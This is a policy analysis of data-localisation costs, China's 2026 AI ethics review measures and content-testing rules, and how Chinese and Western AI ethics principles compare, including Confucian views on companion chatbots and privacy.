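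The estimated 4.5% loss comes from a scenario in which every country approves data transfers case by case, although it is widely quoted as the cost of ending data flows. Governments can be strict or lenient in giving approval. If every country approved as large a share of applications as China's regulator does, the loss might be smaller than 4.5%, while a worldwide ban could cost much more.

For localisation laws, the model leaves existing transfer restrictions in place.

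| Scenario for localisation | What countries do | World GDP | World exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No localisation | All abolish their localisation laws | +0.18% | +0.26% |
| Local storage | All require storage at home but let copies leave | +0.04% | +0.19% |
| Export ban in three sectors | All require local storage and ban exports in finance, telecommunications and computer services | −0.56% | −0.95% |
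| General export ban | All do the same across the whole economy | −4.63% | −8.49% |

Requiring local storage everywhere would produce a small gain because countries that now ban data exports would have to relax their laws, and the benefit would slightly outweigh the cost to countries that have no storage rule today. That cost, about 0.1% of world GDP, is probably the fairest estimate of what a local-copy rule costs by itself. It is low because total costs would rise by only about 0.4% even in the worst-affected sector.

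An export ban on three sectors is much more expensive, and a general ban costs about eight times as much as that. The general ban has almost the same effect as fully restricting transfers. The cost of a localisation law therefore depends far more on whether it lets copies of the data leave the country than on whether it requires the original to be kept there.

### How much of this depends on trust?

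Safeguards produce better results than no rules in the model because of their effect on trust. Abolishing all transfer restrictions raises world GDP by 1.28% if only the savings from cheaper trade are counted, but lowers it by 0.91% when the loss of trust is included. Assuming the effect grows in proportion to the loss of trust, abolishing the rules would raise GDP if the true effect were less than about three-fifths of the size assumed in the model.

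The assumption comes from an online questionnaire that 85 companies completed in May and June 2022. Twenty-five of them were in Japan, and three-quarters of the 85 were large firms. On average, they expected open safeguards to raise their data-management costs by 9.5% and, through greater trust, their sales by 13.5%, though about a third did not know. The economists used the ratio between these two increases to convert the higher export costs in the model into higher demand.

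This is weak evidence for such an important part of the model. The companies guessed how customers would react, and nobody surveyed the customers. The two percentages also measure different things, because data management was only about 11% of these companies' expenses, while the increase in sales applied to their whole business. And since the model fixes the ratio, a safeguard that makes exporting more expensive automatically produces more trust. The OECD/WTO study itself warns that the companies are not a representative sample.

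The model also assumes that customers trust companies no more under case-by-case approval than under no rules, so their trust falls when a country moves from safeguards to stricter control. The fall in trust accounts for about 1.8 percentage points of the 4.5% loss under full restriction, and higher trade costs account for the other 2.7. A Chinese official could reasonably object that a government review might reassure customers at least as much as a contract between two companies. The model includes no evidence that would settle this.

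Trust affects the localisation results as well. Abolishing localisation laws raises world GDP by 0.18%, but about 0.13 points of this come from greater trust, because countries that lift their export bans come under rules with safeguards. Without this effect, the gain is only about 0.05%. The OECD found no trust benefit from localisation itself, reasoning that where data is stored does not necessarily affect how well it is protected. Prince and Wallsten's experiment supports this, since most people cared much more about whether a service shared their data than about where it went. But the experiment doesn't show whether safeguards increase sales, or by how much.

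### Could protection pay off later?

Supporters of localisation, who argue that a new industry needs protection at the start, have a good objection to these estimates. A model that ignores how protected companies may become cheaper and better as they grow will count the early costs and miss the later gains. The OECD/WTO study acknowledges that its model leaves out economies of scale in digital industries and the way some services become more useful as more people join them. The economists knew of no trade model that includes these effects.

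The reply shows that the model could be wrong about the long run, but it doesn't show that the gains exist. The data-centre study comes closest to testing them, and its results are mixed. Construction increased in downstream economies after rules became stricter, but a data centre needs few staff once it is running, and much of the profit may go to a foreign operator. Local companies outside China accounted for only 11% of the investment that Richardson and colleagues recorded. Kässi and Lehdonvirta cite earlier research which found that cutting companies off from foreign information reduced innovation.

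Protecting domestic cloud companies seems most likely to work in a country with a very large market and local companies that can already run data centres well, such as China or India. The case for it is weakest in low-income countries. Kässi and Lehdonvirta found almost no extra construction in small economies, and in the OECD/WTO model, low-income countries would gain more than 1% of GDP from abolishing existing localisation laws. The long-run effect is uncertain even in these countries, because neither study measures whether domestic cloud companies lower their prices or improve their services after a law protects them.

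## What does China's official technology ethics require?

China requires organisations to get an ethics committee's approval before they start AI research or development that could threaten people's health or dignity, public order or the environment. The committee usually belongs to the organisation itself. Three kinds of AI work, including the development of systems that can influence public opinion, also need a second review by experts whom the government convenes. Chinese officials and their advisers began with lists of principles in 2019 and turned them into binding procedures between 2023 and 2026.

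### From principles to procedure

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the world's first gene-edited babies. Caixin's *In Depth* (2023) recounts the almost universal condemnation that followed. Chinese investigators found that he had forged the ethics approval. China already had hospital ethics committees, but the case showed how easily a determined researcher could get round them.

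In June 2019, an expert committee set up by the Ministry of Science and Technology issued China's first official principles for AI. There were eight: harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusiveness and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. Agile governance means that regulators should adjust the rules as the technology changes. Most of the eight would look familiar in a European or American document, though scholars disagree about whether the words mean the same thing. The principles were not binding, and they gave developers no way to check whether a particular system was fair or controllable.

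The same committee's ethical norms of September 2021 were also advisory, but more specific. They set out six general norms, such as protecting privacy and strengthening accountability, and 18 detailed ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. Under the norms, people should be free to refuse an AI service, to stop using it whenever they like and to halt the system.

In March 2022 the central offices of the Communist Party and the government issued a policy on the ethics of science and technology. CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), a translation of the policy, lists five principles for all of science: advance human wellbeing, respect the right to life, uphold fairness and justice, control risks, and stay open and transparent. The policy places scientific work under the Party's "centralized and unified leadership" and calls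 for an ethics system that suits China's national conditions. It makes universities, hospitals and companies responsible for policing their own research. It also lists punishments for individuals, from loss of funding and honours to Party discipline for Party members.

General review measures that took effect in December 2023, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), introduced the procedure. They cover research that involves people, personal data or laboratory animals, and other work that may pose ethical risks. They also list seven kinds of research that need a second review. Four are biomedical, such as altering the genes of human embryos, and three concern AI. AI developers therefore had to seek ethics review more than two years before China issued separate measures for them. A project with foreign partners must pass the reviews that each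 partner's country requires.

Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, the AI clause in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms for AI, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives companies no new duty. *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, interprets the clause as a call for a more practical way to apply ethics. The AI review measures came out three months later, but they cite the 2022 opinions, the 2023 measures and the law on scientific progress as their basis, and mention the Cybersecurity Law only for penalties.

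### The AI review measures of 2026

Ten government bodies adopted the AI measures on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, and published them in early April. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology leads the group, which includes the science, education and health ministries, the central bank and the CAC. The measures apply only to work done inside mainland China, but China has also sponsored an international plan, described in Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026).

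Under China's 2023 measures, an organisation must form an ethics committee if it works in AI, medicine or the life sciences and its research involves ethically sensitive areas. Others may form one if they need it. The article on committees in China's new AI ethics rules refers back to these measures. The introduction to Geopolitechs' English translation, *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, suggests a broader requirement, that every organisation developing AI must have a committee. An organisation first assesses the risks of its own project, so a company that makes software for spotting cracked tiles would probably conclude that it has nothing to submit.

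A committee needs at least seven members. They must include specialists in AI technology and its applications, in ethics and in law, as well as both men and women and people from outside the organisation. Meetings need at least five members, and two-thirds of those present must agree on a decision.

An organisation with no suitable committee can hire a "service center", a new kind of body that local or national authorities may set up at an existing institution. Researchers without an employer must use one. These centres can also advise companies and train their staff.

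The project leader submits a plan of the work, an assessment of its ethical risks, and a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity. The plan covers funding, algorithms, sources of data, test methods, intended uses and expected users. The assessment includes plans for monitoring the risks and responding to emergencies.

The committee has 30 days from accepting an application, or longer in complicated cases, to approve the project, approve it with changes or reject it. It must give reasons for a rejection. Applicants have three working days to appeal, but the appeal goes to the same committee. Two members may handle a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life. In a public emergency, the committee should finish its review within 72 hours.

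After approving a project, the committee normally checks it again within 12 months and can suspend or end it. The project leader must also report any change in the risks without waiting for the next check.

#### High-risk work

Three kinds of development need a second review after the committee has given its initial approval:

- systems that integrate people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
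- models, apps and other systems able to influence public opinion, mobilise people or guide "social consciousness"
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

These categories repeat the three AI items on the 2023 list almost word for word. The government can change the list as technology develops.

Most organisations apply for the second review through their provincial government. Centrally controlled state-owned companies and institutions directly under central bodies apply to the relevant ministry. The authorities convene a panel of at least five experts, which checks whether the committee followed the rules and judged the risks reasonably. The panel should reply within 30 days, and the committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. These projects should have follow-up checks at least every six months.

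#### Exemptions and penalties

A system may not need the second review if another official procedure it must go through, such as algorithm registration, includes ethical requirements. The committee's review is still compulsory. SESEC explains the exemption as a way to avoid duplicate paperwork. The exemption could be very wide, because chatbots and recommendation systems that can influence public opinion generally have to be registered with the CAC before the public can use them. The measures do not specify which registrations count, but if most do, few of these systems will reach an expert panel.

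The measures contain no fines of their own. Offenders face penalties under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the PIPL, the law on scientific progress and other rules, so the likely punishment depends on what else went wrong. A developer that skips its review and also leaks personal data could face a heavy fine under the PIPL. If it skips the review but harms nobody, the law on scientific progress is the more obvious basis for a penalty. That law lets the authorities order corrections, recover public money and bar people from state-funded projects, but these penalties may not deter a privately funded company.

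### A companion chatbot goes through review

Suppose a company in Chengdu wants to build a chatbot for retired people who live alone. The chatbot will remember earlier conversations, speak in a warm voice and call each user every evening. The project clearly poses risks to mental health, so its leader applies to the company's ethics committee, which must consider six criteria.

| Criterion | What the committee examines | A question about the chatbot |
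|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Social and scientific value, and whether the benefits justify the risks | Will users feel less lonely, or stop seeing their friends? |
| Fairness and justice | Choice of training data, and protection from bias and exploitation | Does it understand people who speak Sichuanese? |
| Controllability and trustworthiness | Reliability in unusual situations, users' control, and emergency plans | What does it do if a user mentions suicide at night? |
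| Transparency and explainability | Disclosure of how the system works and what could go wrong | Do users understand that no person is calling them? |
| Accountability and traceability | Records of data, algorithms and models, and staff qualifications | Can the company find out why it gave dangerous advice? |
| Privacy | Protection of data during collection, storage and use | Who can read or listen to the conversations? |

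The measures do not specify how much weight each criterion carries. Complete recordings would help the company trace a dangerous answer, but they would do more damage if they leaked. The committee might approve the project on condition that the company keeps technical logs for a year and deletes the recordings after a month, though another committee could reasonably choose different periods.

If the committee accepts the application on 1 March, it should decide by 31 March. It then has to settle whether the project is on the high-risk list. The chatbot is meant to affect people's emotions, but the measures do not define a system that integrates people and machines. The phrase may refer mainly to devices such as brain implants. A cautious company would ask the provincial authorities. If they want a second review and receive the request on 1 April, their panel should reply by 1 May. If the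 committee then gives final approval on 6 May, the first follow-up is due by 6 November.

Suppose that in August the company decides to let the chatbot recommend health supplements. Lonely users may trust it more than they would an advertisement, so the project leader has to report the change. The committee can suspend the work while it reviews the new feature. If the committee finds a major change in the risks, the company must also go back to the expert panel.

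Ethics approval alone does not allow the company to launch the service. The company would also have to follow a separate rule on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, which the law firm Latham & Watkins links to fears about emotional dependence and the exploitation of vulnerable users. According to a University of Cologne commentary, the provider must warn users who seem to rely on the service too much and give every user a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It may not keep people talking when they try to leave. The provider also needs a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

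The December 2025 draft of this rule required providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). These assessments could have intruded on users' privacy, although the draft also required providers to protect it. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes the final rule as milder in several respects but stricter about children. The final rule bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for users under 14.

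### "Core socialist values"

Article 4 of the rules on generative AI that the CAC and six other agencies issued in 2023 requires both providers and users of generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a model that a laboratory is only testing internally. The ethics review measures do not mention these values.

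The Party's official list has 12 values: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. General values such as patriotism and harmony are hard to test for in a chatbot, but Article 4 lists specific content that a service must not produce, including content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the national image, or undermines national unity or social stability. It also bans material that many other countries restrict, such as incitement to terrorism.

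A technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee turned this into tests in 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, the first group of which concerns core socialist values. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 of these questions. It must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse.

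A further set of questions covers subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. The model may refuse no more than 5% of those in the sample, so to pass it has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way rather than avoid politics altogether.

A service can comply with China's content rules and still fail its ethics rules, or the reverse. The Chengdu chatbot might answer every political question as the content rules require and still make its users dangerously dependent. A chatbot that gave an accurate account of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square would break the content rules, though the account would raise no obvious problem under most of the six ethics criteria. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the earlier AI rules concentrated on content safety, algorithms and data protection and offered only limited guidance on ethics. The 2026 measures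 add some of the missing guidance but leave the content rules in place.

### The pilot and other attempts to make review work

China began testing the new system almost at once. On 9 May 2026 the industry ministry announced a pilot in provinces and cities with national AI development zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) attributed the decision partly to growing problems with algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence. The pilot ran from 1 June to 30 November, and each provincial-level government could nominate one or two cities.

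According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, the cities were to set up committees and service centres, review real projects, and help turn what they learned into technical standards. The whole programme was to produce more than five standards and a database of risk cases. Provincial authorities had to carry out at least three expert reviews of high-risk work. Three reviews in six months are enough to try out the procedure but too few to show whether different panels would judge similar projects alike.

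The ministry does not seem to have published any results as of early December 2026. In August its vice minister, Xin Guobin, said only that several cities were being organised to carry out reviews, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). The most useful results would be how many projects the committees changed or refused, and why. Cities that perform well will receive publicity, favourable policies and funding. This gives them a reason to report many new committees and completed reviews, but not necessarily to stop a promising local company's project.

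Some Chinese experts openly criticise how review works in practice. Liu Junrong, an ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, said that committees' abilities vary widely and that not all members know fields such as brain implants and stem cells. *AI与伦理* (张, 2026), a report on AI and medical ethics, also quotes Liu's warning that researchers must actually follow the approved plan. Liu wants committees to hire independent advisers when they lack expertise. The AI measures allow this, but the advisers cannot vote.

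At the first meeting of a national society for science and technology ethics in November, Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued that there is consensus on technology ethics but not enough action. Science and Technology Daily reported that Jiang considers the principles hard to apply because they lack concrete standards of measurement. The society, which the 2022 opinions had called for, plans to work on standards and training, according to Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026). *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Wei Yiming, who chairs the industry ministry's expert committee on ethics, also wants principles turned into measurable technical indicators.

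Guidance on AI in medical imaging, issued in August 2026 by a branch of the national ethics commission, shows what more concrete standards might look like. Under the guidance, which 刘 (2026) describes in *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步*, patients must be able to withdraw permission to use their data, and researchers must make sure nobody can identify patients from the processed images. Researchers must also test an algorithm on different machines, in different hospitals and with different groups of patients. A committee can check whether they have done this, but would find it much harder to measure whether a companion chatbot improves human well-being.

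### How independent is a committee?

A Chinese ethics committee can be fairly independent of the researchers it reviews. Members must declare conflicts of interest and stay out of cases that affect them, and the organisation must provide the committee with staff and money and let it work independently. But the organisation appoints the members, and most of them may be its own employees. The measures require some outside members but don't say how many. If the Chengdu company's survival depends on its chatbot, an employee on the committee will find it hard to vote against the project.

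Service centres avoid this problem, but they have a conflict of interest if they earn money by advising the companies whose projects they review. The measures forbid a centre to carry out both the first and second reviews of the same project, but do not expressly forbid it to review a project it has advised on. MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reports that a research institute under the industry ministry is preparing a centre that would offer both advice and reviews.

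Independence from the state is much more limited. Government bodies write the criteria, supervise the committees and convene the expert panels. The industry ministry leads on AI ethics and is also responsible for developing the AI industry, so it has reason to want quick reviews. Under the 2023 measures, expert panels must take into account the needs of technological development and China's actual situation.

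Political aims may also affect reviews. In its introduction to a draft of the AI measures, CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* describes the reviews as checking that technology does not undermine "the Communist Party-led social order". This is CSET's interpretation, since the opening articles use the more neutral term "public order", but it is plausible because the high-risk list includes systems that can mobilise people or influence what they think.

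A committee can still be useful when the state sets its criteria. A member can object, without challenging any government policy, that a chatbot exploits lonely people, and most commercial projects probably raise questions like this. Objecting is harder when the state itself wants the technology, such as software to detect protests before they start. The measures don't expressly stop a committee from refusing such a project, but the committee would have to tell its supervisors that their idea of public order was wrong. Outsiders would be unlikely to learn of the dispute, because organisations must register their committees and high-risk projects with the government but don't have to publish individual decisions.

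American institutional review boards, which examine research on human subjects, also apply criteria written by the government, but under federal rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying the research. Chinese committees must consider a project's value to society and its expected uses, so their task is broader and it matters more who defines a benefit. The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, imposes legal duties on others and sets its own fines, but it has no general system of ethics committees.

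## Do China and the West mean different things by the same principles?

China and the West differ only partly in what they mean by the same principles. Chinese and Western documents list mostly the same principles, and scholars in both places worry about many of the same harms. The clearest difference is that European principles protect people from governments as well as companies, while Chinese ones deal mainly with companies. Some scholars attribute this to Confucian tradition and others to Communist Party rule. The evidence better supports the political explanation, although Chinese philosophers do have ideas about AI that Western AI ethics mostly lacks.

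### How far the lists agree

For the best-known count of AI principles, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Jobin, Ienca and Vayena collected 84 sets of guidelines from governments, companies and other bodies. According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, they sorted the contents into 11 broad values. No value appeared in all 84 documents, but transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy were common enough to suggest that opinion was converging.

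The agreement was largely among Western institutions. Bodies in the United States issued 20 of the documents, bodies in the EU 19 and bodies in the United Kingdom 14, together almost two-thirds of the total. The study appeared in June 2019, the same month as China's first official AI principles, so it is very unlikely to have included them.

In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) coded 74 national AI strategies. Ethical use of AI appears in 68 of them, but the strategies differ much more on human-rights goals, public involvement and principles such as diversity and inclusion. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which a government adopts ethical language without acting on it. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) finds a similar pattern in frameworks from the EU, the United States, China and the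 engineers' association IEEE. All four endorse transparency, accountability and fairness to some degree, but the Western frameworks put more weight on individual rights, while China's puts more on benefits to society and the state.

In an essay for the British innovation foundation Nesta, Danit Gal, an adviser to a United Nations panel on digital cooperation, examined three sets of Chinese principles from 2019 that had government backing: the Beijing AI Principles, a draft pledge by the AI industry, and the eight official principles of June. Gal considers it a Western misconception that China has no debate on AI ethics. All three sets largely match international principles, except on harmony, which the Beijing principles express as "optimising symbiosis". Gal calls the use of this concept in ethics unique to China, but adds that it had not yet moved beyond discussion.

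Gal also describes the industry pledge's call for ethical reviews and self-governance as unique in the world, and this may have been a more important exception than harmony. China has since made ethics review compulsory for risky AI projects, and harmony is not among the six criteria that the review committees apply.

The lists may overlap because the same technology causes the same problems everywhere. A post from the United Nations University suggests that the way AI systems work limits how far cultures can diverge in their values for AI. This seems right for faults, such as a face-recognition system mistaking one person for another. It is less convincing when the system works correctly and people disagree about who may use it.

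### The same words, pair by pair

Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, argue that the shared vocabulary hides different meanings. They compared China's eight principles of 2019 with seven requirements that an EU expert group published the same year. In their view, the Chinese text points out a direction in which AI should develop, while the European text sets limits on it. The table combines their comparison with a shorter version by Fung, in *Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?*

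| Principle | EU guidelines | Chinese principles |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | No discrimination by gender, ethnicity, disability and so on | Progress for all industries, smaller gaps between regions, no data monopolies |
| Privacy | Protection from companies and the state | Protection from companies and malicious users |
| Transparency | A requirement, so that people can contest decisions | Something to "continuously improve" |
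| Safety | A fall-back plan in case something goes wrong | Something to improve continuously |
| Responsibility | People can seek redress for harmful decisions | Developers show social responsibility and self-discipline |

Some of the other principles are harder to match. Fung and Etienne reasonably pair China's "harmony and friendship" with the EU's "societal and environmental well-being". But they also pair "tolerance and sharing" with "human agency and oversight", though the two have little in common, and China's "agile governance" has no counterpart.

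Suppose a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan. Under the European idea of fairness, the bank should check whether the system turns down women or disabled people who would repay as reliably as anyone else. Under the Chinese idea, it should check whether businesses in poorer provinces can get loans at all. The bank could pass one test and fail the other, but it can apply both. Fung and Etienne similarly consider the two sets of principles complementary and want countries to adopt them together.

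Privacy is harder to reconcile. Fung and Etienne write that the Chinese state keeps full access to personal data, and that citizens readily accept this because Confucian tradition teaches them to trust the heads of state and family. A European regulator could not simply add this idea to its own, because European law treats the state as one of the main threats to privacy.

Their contrast between European rules and Chinese encouragement is much less convincing now. The EU text says AI "must be fair", while the Chinese one says developers should eliminate prejudice "as much as possible". They wrote that the Chinese principles "are not paths to regulation", but within five years China had binding rules on personal data, chatbots and ethics review. The EU's guidelines were voluntary, so a company could ignore a "must" in them as easily as an "as much as possible". The Chinese text is also far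 shorter, which may explain some of its vagueness better than a difference in philosophy does.

### Who decides what "human rights" means?

Under China's 2019 principle of harmony, AI development should safeguard "societal security" and respect human rights. According to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 report from MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, "societal security" means stability and collective well-being as the Party defines them, and the mention of human rights doesn't commit the Party to liberal democratic values. A European reader would probably assume that human rights limit what the state may do for the sake of security.

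MERICS bases this on the Party's claim to be the only legitimate representative of the people as a whole, and on the priority it gives security and stability over personal privacy and individual rights. The Party can therefore use AI to monitor Uyghurs in Xinjiang, whom it presents as a terrorist threat, and still say it protects the majority from harmful AI. The same reasoning explains why Chinese data law restricts companies but leaves the police almost free to collect and use personal data.

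MERICS agrees with Fung and Etienne that privacy in China offers little protection from the state, but they disagree about why. The political explanation explains more of the facts, because a tradition of trusting the head of the family might account for why people tolerate surveillance in general, but not for why the state watches one ethnic group more closely than the rest.

MERICS is less convincing when it suggests that "human-machine harmony" may be meant to prepare society for more monitoring. Zeng Yi, who led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles and sat on the committee behind the official ones, has given a different reason for the idea. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (Junhua Zhu, 2022) quotes an interview in which Zeng called human-centred principles short-sighted because they neglect nature and the possibility that future AI will be conscious or a moral agent. The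 Party may well find the phrase useful for other purposes, but that would not show what its drafters meant.

The Party's definitions also leave room for genuine debate. In 2018 Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, claimed that people in China worried less about privacy and would readily trade some of it for convenience, and social media users attacked him for it. The following year, a visitor sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for introducing face scans at the entrance, and won. Other lawsuits followed, and lawmakers tightened the rules on biometric data. MERICS accepts that many Chinese scholars and citizens are sincerely concerned. People also criticised official monitoring apps during the pandemic, but the clearest victories were against businesses.

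Western governments use their terms inconsistently too. *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics* (Hine and Floridi, 2022) found that an American executive order of 2019 seemed to treat privacy as separate from "American values", while an official report a year later counted it among them. Democracies also use the technology they warn about. Fung and Etienne cite a Carnegie Endowment study in which 51% of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37% of closed autocracies. Those figures don't show how each country limits that use. A German who objects to a police database can go to a court that the government does not control, and that court may define privacy differently. In China the Party controls the legal system, so its definition of privacy is usually final.

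### Harmony without conformity

Chinese philosophers have developed a separate line of argument that draws little on official documents. *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* (Di Toro, 2026) brings together several of these philosophers, who write from Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist perspectives.

Confucian ethics begins with relationships. Scholars often call it role ethics, because what people ought to do depends on whether they are acting as a parent, a friend or an official. The tradition names five basic relationships: ruler and official, father and son, husband and wife, older and younger brother, and friend and friend. Di Toro describes all five as hierarchical, but both people in each relationship have duties. A son must love and respect his father, and the father must love, raise and educate his son.

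In Confucian thought, nobody becomes fully human alone. Its central virtue is *ren*, or humaneness, written with a character that combines the signs for "person" and "two". People acquire *ren* through their dealings with others and a long process of learning. A rights theorist, by contrast, starts with individuals who already have claims against everyone, including strangers and the state, and asks whether a relationship respects those claims. A Confucian would also ask how the relationship affects the character of the people in it.

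Harmony is the goal of all this, and Li Chenyang argues that outsiders often misunderstand it. Li describes it as a "dynamic, generative process" in which people balance their differences and change one another, which requires a certain tension. In the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, the noble person seeks harmony without conforming, and the petty person conforms without harmony. By this standard, an ethics committee whose members all vote with the boss is conforming. It would come closer to harmony if the members argued with the engineers until both sides had changed their minds about something. Fung and Etienne describe harmony as a balance that avoids conflict, which leaves out much of this tension and mutual change.

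The distinction matters to anyone building Chinese values into AI. *PICACO* (2025), a paper on making language models respect several values at once, represents Confucianism by four items from a psychologist's list of basic human values: benevolence, conformity, tradition and security. A model that followed these values might conform in the way the *Analects* attributes to the petty person. The choice has some basis, though, because Confucian ethics also prizes ritual and deference to elders, and the former president Hu Jintao promoted a "harmonious society" from 2004, when stability was a priority for the Party. Li defends one interpretation of a tradition that rulers have often interpreted differently.

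Song Bing proposes compassion alongside harmony as a basic value for AI. In Buddhism, compassion comes from the belief that all beings are connected and that all sentient creatures suffer, so it does not involve looking down on the sufferer. Song also argues that Chinese people are more relaxed about powerful AI because none of China's three main traditions places humans at the top of the universe. The EU's guidelines, by contrast, give human beings "a unique and inalienable moral status of primacy".

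These philosophers disagree about what follows for AI. Li uses Daoism to argue that people may learn from AI that they are not so special, and that their future may lie in merging with it. Robin Wang, also drawing on Daoism, thinks AI cannot grasp *ziran*, the spontaneity Daoists value, though it might learn to adapt better to the unexpected. Gan Chunsong, writing about Confucian ethics, worries most about education. Learning involves joy, frustration and a bond with a teacher, and Gan fears that people who hand their thinking over to AI will lose the social side of learning.

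Official policy has adopted only some of this. China's 2021 ethical norms mention harmony between people and computers, but they also call for "people-centred" AI and hold humans ultimately responsible, which is closer to the European position than to Song's.

Zeng Yi tried to get harmony into UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI ethics. According to Zhu, several Asian and African experts and government representatives supported "harmonious symbiosis" as a core value. Others could not accept the word "harmony" or the phrase "a community with a shared future for mankind", which is also a slogan of Chinese foreign policy. The final text includes the phrase "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies" and says that AI should not threaten the coexistence of humans, other living beings and the environment. It kept much of the idea in different words, which suggests that the objection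 was partly to China's diplomatic language.

### Privacy and companion robots

Confucian and rights-based analyses would differ on a case involving the imagined chatbot from Chengdu, which calls retired people every evening. Suppose one user is a widow whose son lives in another city. He is worried about her and asks the company for her conversations.

On a rights-based view, the mother's conversations are private. The company needs her consent unless she is in danger or can no longer decide for herself, and her son's good intentions make little difference. A Confucian would take his worry more seriously, because he has a duty to look after her. But that duty also counts against the request, because secretly reading her conversations is a poor substitute for calling her, and she may never trust him again if she finds out. The company might do better to encourage them to talk. Both views could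 lead it to refuse, though a Confucian would be more willing to make an exception for family.

Fung extends the family comparison to the state, noting that Chinese parents routinely see their children's personal information to guide and protect them. Confucian texts give reasons to resist comparing the state to a family in this way. An official with a database does not have the relationship a son has with his mother, whom he knows and whose trust he cannot betray without living with the consequences. A ruler also has duties according to the Confucian philosopher Mencius, whom Hine and Floridi quote. He held that the people matter most and the ruler least, and that a ruler who endangers the state should be replaced.

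A Confucian can therefore condemn surveillance that mainly serves those in power, but Confucian ethics gives the widow less help in stopping it. Legal rights matter most when rulers do not behave like good parents. Without them, she can say that a good ruler would not read her messages, but she has no rule to cite and no independent body to hear her complaint.

Confucian ethics recognises a harm from companion robots that a list of rights can miss. A company can tell a widow that she is talking to a machine, obtain her consent, protect her recordings and let her cancel at any time. Her son may still ring less often because he knows that the chatbot will call her. Her rights are intact, but she and her son have both lost something, and he is neglecting a duty that no machine can perform for him. Liu JeeLoo leaves filial piety off the list of values for AI because it depends on human family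 ties and emotions.

Liu would base the ethics of social robots on Confucian virtues, and one of Liu's proposed rules is that robots must help people in their "pursuit of moral improvement". Under this rule, the chatbot might encourage the widow to visit a neighbour, or remind her son to call. A defender of individual rights would ask who decides what counts as improvement. A company that can shape a lonely person's character has a great deal of power over her, even if it means well, and a government could tell the company what to teach. Liu's rules would also need to give users something like a right to be left alone.

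### What Chinese academics write about

Most Chinese research on AI ethics deals with more familiar problems. Zhu reviewed 262 articles published in leading Chinese journals between 2011 and 2020, the great majority of them from 2020. Privacy was the most common concern, appearing in 99 articles, followed by equality in 95 and threats to human agency in 88. A frequent complaint was "big data backstabbing", in which a shopping site uses what it knows about its customers to charge them different prices for the same product.

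Some results support Fung and Etienne's account of fairness. Chinese scholars mentioned sexist and racist algorithms but rarely analysed them, and wrote more about unequal access to technology and the power of tech monopolies. Other results count against that account. The scholars recommended new laws more often than new ethical principles (69 articles against 52), which hardly suggests a preference for gentle guidance. They cited the EU's GDPR in 43 articles and its AI ethics guidelines in 40, but China's official principles in only 21.

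Zhu found that scholars disagreed sharply about future advanced AI. Some insisted that humans must remain at the centre of ethics, while others, including Song, argued that Eastern traditions support a different relationship between people and machines. This disagreement makes it hard to speak of "the Chinese view", even within China's universities.

When scholars gave examples of AI going wrong, they mostly chose foreign companies. Google appeared in 41 articles and Facebook in 32, compared with eight for ByteDance and five for Baidu. The scholars said very little about the government's face-recognition and social credit systems. Zhu could not establish whether they avoided these subjects or journals rejected articles about them.

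*Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics* (Jiang, 2025), a master's thesis from Helsinki, uses a larger and more recent set of articles, with 844 from Chinese institutions and 598 from EU ones, published between 2015 and 2024. Jiang used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to label the topics each article discussed. Privacy and human autonomy were major concerns in both regions. Chinese authors wrote more about security, the danger of losing control of AI, and legislation, while European authors wrote more about transparency, fairness, inclusion and human oversight. Over the decade, Chinese authors increasingly discussed transparency, privacy and fairness, though they tended to avoid the term "human rights".

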